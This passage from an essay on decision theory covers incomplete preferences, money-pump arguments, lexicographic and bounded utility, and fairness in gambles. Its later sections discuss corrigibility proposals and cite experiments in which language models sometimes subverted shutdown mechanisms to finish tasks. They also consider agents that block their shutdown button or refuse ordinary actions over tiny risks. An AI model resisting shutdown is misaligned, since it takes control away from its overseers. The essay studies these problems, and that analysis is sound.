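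In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that the result holds in both directions. Preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions if and only if they are transitive, rank every gamble at least as high as itself, and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. This continuity condition requires that if a weak preference holds for every pair in a convergent sequence of pairs of gambles, it also holds for the limit pair.

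The proof idea is geometric when there are finitely many outcomes. Independence implies that whether the agent likes X at least as much as Y depends only on how their probabilities differ. The differences that favour X form a convex cone, because scaling up a favourable difference or adding two together gives another. A closed convex cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat boundary, and each half-space supplies one utility function.

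The set of functions is not unique. Adding the average of the two functions to the set leaves the represented preferences unchanged, because the average agrees with both functions whenever they agree with each other. The preferences do determine the full family of functions that results from adding the functions together, rescaling them, shifting their zero points and taking limits.

The decision theorist Robert Nau extended the approach in 2006 to acts without stated probabilities. He dropped completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's conditions and strengthened the requirement that a prize be worth the same in every state. The result is a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one act to another only when every pair gives the same ranking. The maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urn also uses a set, but it reduces the set to a single number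 for each bet, so the agent can always rank the bets.

### A pump that tempts the agent

The agent holds the egg and knows that a dealer will make two offers. The dealer will first offer to swap the egg for the album. If the agent accepts, the dealer will offer to swap the album for the egg less $1. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept the first swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg less $1 either, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it will have paid $1 for an egg it could have kept. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this scheme in 1997.

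The agent does not have to accept both swaps. It could keep the egg, or swap once and keep the album, without acting against any preference. The professor with cyclic preferences, by contrast, had to pay. The dealer also takes a risk, because the agent may stop after trading the egg for his album.

Gustafsson agrees that this scheme fails, but for a reason that he later turns against the agent. He thinks it irrational to accept even the first swap. His argument uses decision-tree separability and three other premises:

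- Accepting both swaps is irrational.
- If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but a series of its choices is not, at least one choice in the series is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later.

If the agent accepts both swaps and its preferences are rational, at least one of the swaps must be irrational. By separability, the second swap isn't irrational, because the egg is no longer available at that point and the agent doesn't prefer the album to what it takes instead. So the first swap is irrational, and by the last premise this holds even if the agent goes on to keep the album. A careful agent therefore does not give up an option to reach a choice where it might take a worse version of that option, unless it would prefer the alternative to that worse version.

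This requires even an agent that is certain it would keep the album to refuse the first swap. Gustafsson replies that none of his premises concerns what the agent believes about its later choices. If the agent's tie-breaking habit made it irrational to take the egg less $1 at the second offer, that would block the argument, but it would also violate separability.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes the premise that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Each swap is favoured by one of the two functions above. The second function favours the first swap, by 60 to 40, and the first function favours the second swap, by 59 to 40. Yet both functions score the final result one point below the original egg. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the whole series would never keep the agent from completing it unless some particular swap were wrong. But the second swap could be wrong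 because the agent had already made the first, and only separability rules that out.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Once the agent takes this kind of precaution, Gustafsson can force it to pay. The agent again starts with the egg. The dealer makes up to four offers, and the agent can keep the egg without paying by refusing them all.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
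| Fourth | Album less $1 | Egg | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg or album less $1 | Accepts |
| Second | Egg less $2 | Album, through the third offer | Either |
| First | Egg less $1 | Egg less $2 or album | Accepts |

The reasoning starts from the last offer, where the agent has a gap between the egg and the album less $1, so it might take either. Refusing the album at the third offer could therefore leave it with the album less $1, and could not get it anything better than the album. Precaution therefore requires it to take the album. At the second offer, it might take either the egg less $2 or the album. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to the egg less $2, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg less $1, so the agent pays $1 for an egg it already had.

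The argument shares most of its assumptions, including separability, with the Upfront Money Pump, and adds the three premises behind precaution and a symmetry condition. Under this condition, if a gap remains after some small loss to one option, a gap must also remain after some small loss to the other. Gustafsson defends the condition by arguing that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both equally. An agent with finitely many utility functions always meets it if losses can be arbitrarily small. For such an agent, a gap means that one function strictly favours the egg and another strictly favours the album, so a small enough loss to either option reverses neither preference.

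The weak point is the fourth offer. The agent takes costly precautions at the beginning only because it can't rely on itself to keep the egg at the end, even though its preferences allow it to.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than something it has already turned down. In Chang's scheme, the agent may swap the egg for the album, but it must then refuse the egg minus $1. Thornley argues that this rule never requires the agent to act against a preference.

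His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows every offer in advance, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It will go on only if at least one of them is not worse than X. The rule would make the agent act against a preference if, for example, it preferred Y to Z but had to choose Z because Y was worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would not have gone on.

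The proof also works for a longer list of final options. We start with an option that is not worse than X, and if another option on the list is better, we move to that one. The new option is not worse than X either, because if it were, the old one would be too. Because the list is finite, repeating this step eventually leads to an option that no other option on the list beats, and the agent can take it without breaking the rule.

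But this rule only stops the agent from choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose the dealer offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent that keeps the egg follows the rule but misses a free dollar. Thornley's fuller version also stops the agent from settling for an option when it can see a way to one it prefers. He calls this version Caprice, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with several probability distributions.

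Together, the two parts keep the agent from paying anything in the Precaution Money Pump. It refuses the first offer because it can keep the whole egg. It refuses the second because the egg less $2 is worse than the egg less $1, which it has already turned down. It may accept the album at the third offer. If it refuses the album, it cannot take the album less $1 at the fourth, so it keeps the egg.

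### Whether the rule breaks separability

An agent that starts with a choice between the album and the egg less $1 may take either, but an agent that has already given up the whole egg must take the album. The two agents have the same options left and differ only in their past. Gustafsson considers it a mistake to let that past matter, because doing so means caring about a sunk cost.

This objection has less force here than it had against resolute choice in Allais's problem. A resolute agent keeps to its plan even when it would otherwise now prefer a different option. Thornley's agent considers its past choices only when its preferences permit either option. It has to choose somehow, and going by what it turned down is at least as good as tossing a coin. Gustafsson can still say that the past gives the agent no reason to choose the album, but then it has no reason to choose the egg less $1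 either, and his argument depends on that choice remaining open.

Even if ideally rational agents ignore the options they have passed up, someone who predicts that capable machines will have complete preferences must also show that these machines will ignore them. There is little reason to expect this. A program can keep a list of the options it has turned down and use it to break ties without doing worse by its own standards. Training that penalised programs for taking dominated outcomes would tend to favour programs that used such a list. Gustafsson's pump may show that gaps in preferences are irrational, but it gives no strong reason to think that capable machines won't have them.

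### Agents made of smaller agents

Another argument for completeness, which doesn't depend on a dealer, grew out of a defence of preference gaps that the AI researcher John Wentworth gave in 2019. He pictured an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. No cycle of trades can exploit the committee, because no member would agree to end up worse off, but the committee has no utility function of its own. Wentworth used this to explain how a market could be impossible to exploit without maximising anything.

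John Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell in 2023, argues that such a committee would do better by completing its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for another.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

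John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. But both would like to move from mushroom to pepperoni, so before any offers arrive, they sign a contract giving up their vetoes.

If both men gave up their vetoes completely, one of them might end up worse off. Suppose that over a season, 10 offers would replace a mushroom pizza with an anchovy one, and 40 would replace an anchovy pizza with a pepperoni one, all on different evenings. Without the vetoes, David would gain 2 points on each of the 10 evenings and lose 1 point on each of the 40, for a net loss of 20.

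Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability ¼, then on average 10 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The amount of anchovy stays the same, 10 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and each man gains 10 points. In general, raising John's probability produces more anchovy and raising David's produces less, so some pair of probabilities leaves the amount unchanged.

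The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but ranks neither against C, as with the egg (A), the egg with the dollar (B) and the album (C). If no three options form this pattern, one can sort the options into groups within which the agent has no preference and give each group a number, so a utility function exists. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent without a utility function can always gain by binding itself, and will keep doing so until it has one. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility, because the function ranks only sure outcomes and need not describe the agent's choices between gambles.

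It also depends on how the committee trades. Each member vetoes any step that looks bad in itself, even if the next step would more than make up for it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are oddly short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. Thornley argues that an agent that saw both offers coming would accept anchovy to reach pepperoni, so it would gain nothing from the contract. An agent that didn't see them coming would never learn what it had missed, so it would feel no pressure to change. Something else, such as a designer or a training process that looks further ahead, would have to complete the agent's preferences.

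Wentworth replied that an agent may look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley treats the uncertain offer as a gamble. If an agent that chooses anchovy has an even chance of then being offered pepperoni, and would accept it with probability p, it is choosing between mushroom and a gamble that yields pepperoni with probability p/2 and otherwise anchovy. It may prefer one of these or have a gap between them, and neither choice is dominated.

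This works for one choice at a time. But if the agent uses David's function for some of these choices and John's for others, the season's total can be worse for both men than it would be under another policy. To avoid that, the agent has to compare whole policies, as it does in the next proposal.

### Petersen's rule and the appearance of complete preferences

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states a choice rule of this kind and proves that it works. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent discards any available plan that it considers worse than another, along with any it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the rest, it picks a plan that no other plan beat earlier. In Chang's scheme, the agent discards "swap twice" at the start because it is worse than "keep the egg". After the first swap, the agent still rejects "swap twice" because another plan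 beat it earlier.

An agent that follows this rule never foreseeably accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle of weak preferences in which at least one step is strict. The result also holds when chance events occur along the way. For an agent that re-plans at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This restriction is unnecessary if the agent uses a suitable form of backward induction.

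One objection is that the rule protects the agent only by removing the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth says that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. In support of his claim, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted sum of the agent's utility functions, provided the agent can toss coins. An agent that takes the egg acts as though it gave the first function at least half the weight. An agent that looks ahead will never take the vase, because a coin toss between the egg and the album is better under both functions.

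Petersen calls this worry trammelling and answers it with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay when it set out. Both sides seem partly right. One utility function can account for everything the agent does during a single run, but not for what it does over many fresh starts, when it will sometimes take the egg and sometimes the album, even if the egg comes with a dollar. Treating the agent's preferences as complete therefore loses little when predicting what it will do after it has settled on a plan, but doesn't work for predicting which plan it will settle on.

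Petersen also considers agents that discover new options as they go. If the new choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about, it can choose as freely as before. If new outcomes appear, it may have to reject something it would once have been free to take. However, suppose the outcomes fall into classes such that the agent can rank any two in the same class but no two from different classes. Then at least one outcome from each class always remains open to it.

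The egg and the album do not fall into such classes, because the agent can rank the egg with $25 against either the egg alone or the album, but cannot rank the egg alone against the album. The guarantee therefore covers only pairs that the agent still cannot rank however much one option is improved. Such pairs are rarer than those the agent can rank after a large enough improvement.

### Two opaque boxes

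In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described another difficulty for agents with gaps in their preferences. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Egg | Album |
| Box with the dollar | Album + $1 | Egg + $1 |

Both boxes give an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, but one also contains a dollar. Stochastic dominance favours the box with the dollar. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. But the agent also knows that if it looked inside the boxes, it would not prefer the one with the dollar, however the coin had landed. It may seem that the agent can therefore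 take the same attitude now, without looking.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should take the dollar. They point out that an agent cannot simply copy every attitude it would have if it knew more. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes holds an egg and which holds an egg and a dollar. The agent knows that it would not be indifferent between the boxes if it could look inside, but it should be indifferent before it looks.

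A defender of the plain box might say instead that the agent should count only the coin outcomes where it prefers one prize to the other. Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example involving three equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Egg + $1 | Album | Egg |
| G₂ | Egg | Egg + $1 | Album |
| G₃ | Album | Egg | Egg + $1 |

The agent prefers G₁'s prize to G₂'s on ticket 1 and has a gap between their prizes on every other ticket. If tickets with gaps should not affect its choice between gambles, it should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, it should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, so its preferences would form a cycle.

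Francis and Gustafsson explain that an agent with a gap still has reasons on both sides. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in poetry may know that law pays better and that poetry is more fulfilling. If a coin assigns the careers and one box adds $1 to the salary, the fulfilment cancels out across heads and tails, but the extra dollar does not. They also describe a choice between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday and a gamble. The gamble gives an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amounts should prefer the first job to the gamble, even if they don't prefer it to either job the gamble might yield.

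They also argue directly from transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Suppose poison is worse than both the egg and the album in every way the agent cares about. The agent should not mind which side of a fair coin yields the egg and which yields poison, since the two are easy to compare. The same holds for the album and poison. They then compare four gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
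|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Egg | Album | Poison |
| H₂ | Poison | Album | Egg |
| H₃ | Album | Poison | Egg |
| H₄ | Album | Egg | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before it only in that the poison has swapped tickets with either the egg or the album. The sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore the unchanged ticket, so it is indifferent at each step, and by transitivity it is indifferent between H₁ and H₄. These two gambles have the same result on ticket 3, so the agent can ignore that ticket as well. This leaves a toss between the egg and the album, and the agent is indifferent to which side of the coin gives which prize.

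The agent should therefore be indifferent between the plain box and a box that holds the album on heads and the egg on tails. The box with the dollar is better than that second box however the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain box.

An agent with a set of utility functions reaches the same verdict without this reasoning, because both of its functions assign 50 to the plain box and 51 to the box with the dollar. This agreement adds no separate support for the verdict, since the set model assumes the independence axiom, and someone who makes Allais's choices may also reject the sure-thing principle. But Hare's boxes are not a paradox for an agent that meets every condition except completeness, because it can rank the boxes without ranking the prizes.

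### Why someone might want a machine with gaps

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from a problem in AI safety. A machine with complete preferences will usually prefer either that someone press its shutdown button or that nobody does, and it may give something up to bring about the outcome it prefers. In 2023 he proposed building agents with a gap between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent could still prefer doing its job well to doing it badly when the time of shutdown is the same. Indifference would not be enough, because any small advantage from staying switched on would make the agent prefer to stay on, whereas a gap can remain despite such an advantage.

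The agent's preference for the toss over the vase shows why gaps between sure outcomes are not enough either. An agent that can't rank two shutdown times may still rank gambles over them, which would give it a reason to change the odds that someone presses the button. Thornley therefore adds a condition on gambles, roughly that the agent not mind a shift in probability from one shutdown time to another. His gaps do sort outcomes into the classes that Petersen's guarantee needs, one for each shutdown time.

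Wentworth still worries that an agent might start by choosing a plan that includes blocking the button, and then defend that plan. Petersen accepts that the choice rule alone doesn't prevent this, and relies on Thornley's other conditions to prevent it.

Thornley himself points out a different weakness, which is that an agent may not resist losing the gaps that were supposed to make it accept shutdown. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist a change that would make it prefer Y, since it would then choose what it now considers worse. An agent with a gap between X and Y lacks that reason, because if someone gave it a preference for X, it would choose X, which it doesn't now consider worse than Y.

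## Candy and sudden death: outcomes no chance can offset

An agent can rank every pair of gambles, without cycles or violations of independence, and still have no utility function. An example is the agent from the first section, which wants a second candy bar but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get it. The economist Armen Alchian discussed such a case in 1953, and *Money-Pump Arguments* uses it to illustrate a failure of continuity.

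This agent prefers one candy bar to any gamble between two bars and death, however small the chance of death. Continuity requires some of these gambles to be worse than one bar and others to be better. The agent's preferences meet only the first requirement.

No utility function fits these preferences. If death has utility 0 and two bars have utility 1, then one bar has some utility u below 1, since the agent prefers two bars to one. For any probability p between u and 1, a gamble that yields two bars with probability p and death otherwise has an expected utility of p, which is higher than u, yet the agent prefers the single bar. Setting death at minus infinity doesn't help, because every gamble with any chance of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the agent would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of death and a 99% chance.

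### What people risk for a snack

An agent with utilities of 0 for death, 0.9999999 for one candy bar and 1 for two also refuses a one-in-a-million chance of death for the second bar. But it accepts any risk r below one in ten million, because the gamble's expected utility, 1 − r, is then greater than the 0.9999999 for one bar.

Accepting even one risk of death for a second candy bar proves that a person is not like the candy agent, but no number of refusals can prove that they are. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk may have a utility of 0.9999999999 for one bar. People accept small risks like this all the time. Someone who crosses a busy road to buy a second bar takes a small chance of dying for it, and most people would still cross if a friend reminded them of the traffic. They resemble the agent with the numbers even if they say that no candy bar is worth dying for, because that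 agent would never exchange its life for a bar and could say the same.

### Utilities as lists

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence, one can represent them even without continuity by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. A gamble's value is also a list, and each entry is the average of the corresponding entries for its outcomes. To compare two gambles, one compares their first entries and moves on to the next only if these are exactly equal. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) restates and extends the result. "Non-Archimedean" here describes preferences in which one difference can be infinitely larger than another.

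With finitely many outcomes, the proof can use the cone from the last section, which contains every difference between a preferred gamble and a less preferred one. If the agent's preferences have no gaps, this cone and its mirror image cover every difference to which the agent is not indifferent. A flat boundary separates them, and a difference's distance from it gives the first entry. Continuity would make the agent indifferent to every difference on the boundary. Without it, the agent may still have preferences there, in which case a further boundary within the first gives the next entry. Each step removes one dimension, so n outcomes never need more than n − 1 entries.

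For the candy agent, two entries are enough. Death is (0, 0), one bar is (1, 1) and two bars are (1, 2).

| Option | Chance of survival | Average number of bars |
|---|---|---|
| One bar for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Two bars for certain | 1 | 2 |
| Two bars, with a one-in-a-billion chance of death | 0.999999999 | 1.999999998 |

When survival chances are equal, the agent compares the number of bars, so it prefers two certain bars to one. It prefers one certain bar to the gamble because the gamble has a lower survival chance, regardless of how many bars it offers.

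Outside the example, no option guarantees survival. Suppose the agent has one bar at home and could get another across the road. Its chance of dying in the next hour is 200 in a billion if it stays and 201 in a billion if it goes, so it stays. If going carried a risk of 199 in a billion, it would go, even if it had to leave its only bar behind. The candy matters only when the two risks are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens. Even if the agent already had the second bar, it wouldn't eat it, because eating it carries a small risk of choking.

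If we try to save the model by letting the agent ignore differences in risk below, say, one in ten million, its preferences can form a cycle.

| Option | Chance of death | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 in ten million | 2 |
| Z | 1.2 in ten million | 3 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because each step gives it another bar and it ignores the extra risk. It also prefers X to Z, because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore.

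### Two pumps that almost work

Gustafsson has a separate scheme for each way of violating continuity. In his Lexi-Pessimist Pump, the candy agent holds a gamble that yields two bars unless a one-in-a-trillion accident kills it. A dealer offers to remove the risk for a dollar. The agent prefers one bar to the gamble, so if it also prefers two bars minus a dollar to one bar, it pays. It would still pay the dollar if the risk were a trillion times smaller. An agent with a utility function would pay less and less as the risk shrank.

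The Lexi-Optimist Pump works on agents that prefer any gamble with some chance of the best option to the middle option. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Maggie, who thinks that, compared with staying at home, a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers any chance of the aquarium, even if she would otherwise stay at home, to a certain trip to the park. Suppose she would also rather go to the park than stay at home with an extra dollar. If she is at home with that dollar, she will pay it for any chance of the aquarium. When the chance is tiny, she will almost certainly end up at home without the dollar.

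Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". The professor with cyclic preferences paid for a contract that she could have kept for free, whatever happened. Maggie, however, gets a chance of the aquarium for her dollar, and the candy agent gets rid of a chance of death. To count their payments as irrational, Gustafsson adds a principle called Limit Unexploitability. It forbids an agent that could walk away from paying a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to end up with just what it would have had anyway, minus the payment. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than his ban on paying for what one could certainly have kept for free.

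A cleverer scheme would still need this principle. Gustafsson cites work by Kacper Kowalczyk on a rule that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then that of the next worst, and so on. The rule violates only continuity, and no dealer can lead an agent that follows it to a sure loss. The same is true of agents with lists in general. Because they satisfy independence, they still prefer at each later stage to follow the plan they ranked best at the start, and they never rank that plan below walking away.

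Limit Unexploitability has little force against someone who thinks one good infinitely better than another. Maggie can answer that her purchase is not close to a plain loss, because the remaining chance is worth more to her than any sum of money. Gustafsson replies that she should then pay any finite amount to raise her chance by any amount, which he finds fanatical. But he concedes that infinite differences in preference might justify such behaviour, and that his argument is compelling only if the agent has no such differences, or none that rationality allows. Given the other conditions, having such a difference is the same as violating continuity. So the pumps show Maggie what her preference commits her to, but they give her no separate reason to abandon it.

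### Stakes without a ceiling

Tiny chances can also dominate the choices of an agent that satisfies continuity, if its utilities have no upper limit. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out a further problem, which is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not settle how such an agent should value gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

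In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their average payoff. She also prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. If the game ended after n tosses, with no prize for n tails in a row, its average payoff would be

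½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n dollars.

The full game is better than each shortened version, so Lin prefers it to any sum of money. But the game always pays a finite sum, so a prize better than every finite sum would be certain to turn out better than playing. Therefore, nothing Lin could receive for certain is exactly as good as a ticket to play. Assigning infinite utilities to some outcomes doesn't help, because the ticket would still be better or worse than each of them.

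Lin can also lose money when she plans ahead. Suppose she holds a ticket, and a stranger is coming to tell her how much it has won. He will then offer to swap it for a ticket on another coin, whose results she doesn't know, if she pays him $100. She will accept, because whatever her ticket has won is a finite sum. She can pay $50 now to avoid meeting him. If she meets him, she will end up with the other ticket less $100, which is worse than her own ticket less $50, because the two tickets have the same chances. So she pays the $50, although she could have met him, refused the swap and kept her ticket without paying anything.

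Russell and Isaacs trace the fault to a violation of Countable Independence, which extends independence to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. Suppose we mix gambles X₁, X₂, … in certain proportions and gambles Y₁, Y₂, … in the same proportions. If each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X, the mixture of Ys must be at least as good as the mixture of Xs. If, in addition, any Y with a positive share is strictly better than its X, the mixture of Ys must be strictly better.

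This rules out a utility function with no upper limit. If there were no limit, we could choose a baseline with a utility of 0 and prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let X be the gamble that yields xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. X is better than each of its prizes, by the argument about shortened games. If we replace every prize with X itself, the resulting gamble is still X. But each replacement is an improvement, so Countable Independence would make X better than X, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument rules out utilities with no lower limit.

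So continuity and Countable Independence together require bounded utility. Russell proves that without continuity, Countable Independence still allows lists, possibly infinitely long, in which every entry is bounded. Maggie and the candy agent both satisfy Countable Independence. It rules out an endless series of prizes, each infinitely better than the last, because a gamble over all of them would again be better than any of its prizes.

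Russell and Isaacs defend the condition by saying that the usual arguments for independence also apply to infinite mixtures. Anyone who rejects those arguments in Allais's problem can reject them here too. A more specific objection comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that rationality does not always require avoiding dominated options in infinite cases. Sometimes there is a better plan for every available plan, so the agent has to choose a dominated one. But Lin doesn't have to, because she can keep her ticket without giving anything up, and no other plan dominates that.

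The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* objects to a different argument, which favors Savage's axioms because they imply bounded utility. That argument is circular unless there is other evidence that utility is bounded. Russell and Isaacs avoid this circularity because they start from Lin's losses.

### What a ceiling costs

Suppose an agent's utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving 1,000 lives for certain then has a utility of ½. The agent would choose this over a gamble with a 49% chance of saving any larger number, even trillions, and a 51% chance of saving nobody. If the function flattened out more slowly, the same problem would appear at larger numbers. When its utility is already near 1, such an agent behaves much like the candy agent, because anything it could still gain is small compared with what it could lose.

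An agent that values every life equally has the opposite problem. Instead of saving 1,000 people for certain, it would take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 1,000 trillion, and would almost certainly save nobody. However many people it could save for certain, and however small the chance of saving more, it would gamble if the number it might save were large enough.

Russell and Isaacs distrust the intuition that this is absurd, because people are bad at responding to large numbers. They cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the feeling that an agent with a ceiling cares too little about the trillions. A ceiling doesn't limit what an agent wants, since one can squeeze any unbounded utility function into a bounded range without changing how it ranks sure outcomes,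 but it does change the risks the agent will take.

### A shutdown instruction that outranks every task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose giving up continuity. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They want a robot that shuts down when told to, doesn't shut itself down otherwise, and ranks its tasks independently of the shutdown instruction. Thornley would use preferential gaps for a similar purpose.

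The independence requirement makes utility the sum of the task's utility and a bonus for obeying the instruction. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose it is 10 and each task is worth up to 3. The robot obeys if it has three tasks left, but with four left it could gain 12 by staying on. No fixed bonus works if the number of tasks can keep growing. An infinite bonus would make every obedient course of action infinitely good, so the robot would have no reason to do its tasks well.

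Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a list. The first entry is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total utility of its tasks. This works as long as the robot knows whether each action obeys the instruction. But as in the candy example, the first entry alone decides the choice once actions differ even slightly in their risk of disobedience. If downloading a file for a task added a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fault that makes the robot miss a shutdown command, the robot would refuse to download it. It would rather spend all its time testing its off switch if each test made obedience slightly more likely.

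Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for a rule against killing, which might forbid a robot to drive out for coffee because any drive could kill someone. They think shutdown is easier to handle, since the instruction is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But a robot can have a clear instruction and still not know how likely each of its actions is to interfere with carrying it out.

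Counting only commands the robot has already received would avoid this. But then the first entry would give the robot no reason to keep the switch working, and the second might give it a reason to stop people from issuing the command. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled how decisions unfold over time, and they leave implementing their lists to future work.

The argument against a finite bonus also assumes that the total value of the tasks has no upper limit. If all the robot's tasks together could never be worth more than 1, a bonus of 10 million would outweigh anything it could gain by disobeying with certainty. The robot would still accept an added risk of disobedience below one in ten million for enough useful work, much as people risk crossing a road to buy a snack, and its preferences would satisfy continuity. Its designers would have to accept that it would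 value further tasks less and less as it approached the limit.

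## One treat, two children: preferring the coin toss itself

The candy agent never prefers a gamble to its best possible outcome, though a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, may. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Machina (1989) used the case to defend agents that violate independence in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. He adapted it from Diamond's (1967) criticism of the economist John Harsanyi, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

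Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if every person's preferences and society's preferences all meet the four conditions, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Suppose each child has a utility of 1 with the treat and 0 without it, and the two count equally. The sum is 1 whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat. With a coin toss, each child has an expected utility of ½, so the sum is still 1 and tossing the coin has no advantage.

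Independence leads to the same conclusion without arithmetic. Let A be the outcome in which Abigail gets the treat, and B the one in which Benjamin does. The mother's preferences are A ∼ B and ½A + ½B ≻ A. If we mix each side of A ∼ B half and half with A, the left side is still A and the right side becomes the coin toss, so independence requires her to be indifferent between A and the coin toss. No utility function fits her preferences either, because A and B would have equal utilities, and the coin toss, whose utility is their average, would have the same utility as A.

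Buchak's rule can't account for the mother's preference for the toss. It gives extra or reduced weight to each step up from a worse outcome to a better one, and there is no step between A and B, so the toss is worth exactly as much as either. The mother also violates betweenness, a condition weaker than independence, which requires that a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. Some agents that make Allais's choices satisfy betweenness. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) defended three requirements on choices made in stages and proved that each is equivalent to betweenness for agents whose preferences are continuous and monotone.

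### After the coin lands

Suppose the coin lands heads, so the treat should go to Abigail. If the mother ranks her remaining options as she did at the start, she now prefers another toss to giving Abigail the treat. The same will be true after every later toss, so neither child will ever get the treat. If she slightly favours Abigail but still prefers a toss to giving either child the treat outright, she would also never choose to give it to Benjamin after tails, although the toss was meant to give him a chance.

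A dealer can also make her pay by saying that if the coin lands heads, he will offer to toss it again. She would accept, because she prefers a toss to A. Abigail would then get the treat only if the coin landed heads twice, a one in four chance. If the mother prefers an even toss to those odds, she will pay a small fee in advance to make the dealer leave, even though she could have had the even toss for nothing by refusing the second one. This is the pump from *Money-Pump Arguments* that worked on Buchak's agent when it held a sure million.

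A real mother would hand Abigail the treat, and if Benjamin asked for another toss, she would tell him that he already had his chance. Machina concluded that a choice can rationally depend on possibilities that are no longer open. He defended Allais's choices in the same way.

### Putting fairness into the outcome

Gustafsson gives the usual reply that we have described the outcomes badly. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat by winning a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. If a treat that nobody gets has utility 0, the following utilities would fit what she does.

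| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A child gets the treat by winning the toss | 1 |
| A child gets the treat with no toss | 0.8 |
| A child gets the treat after losing the toss | 0.5 |

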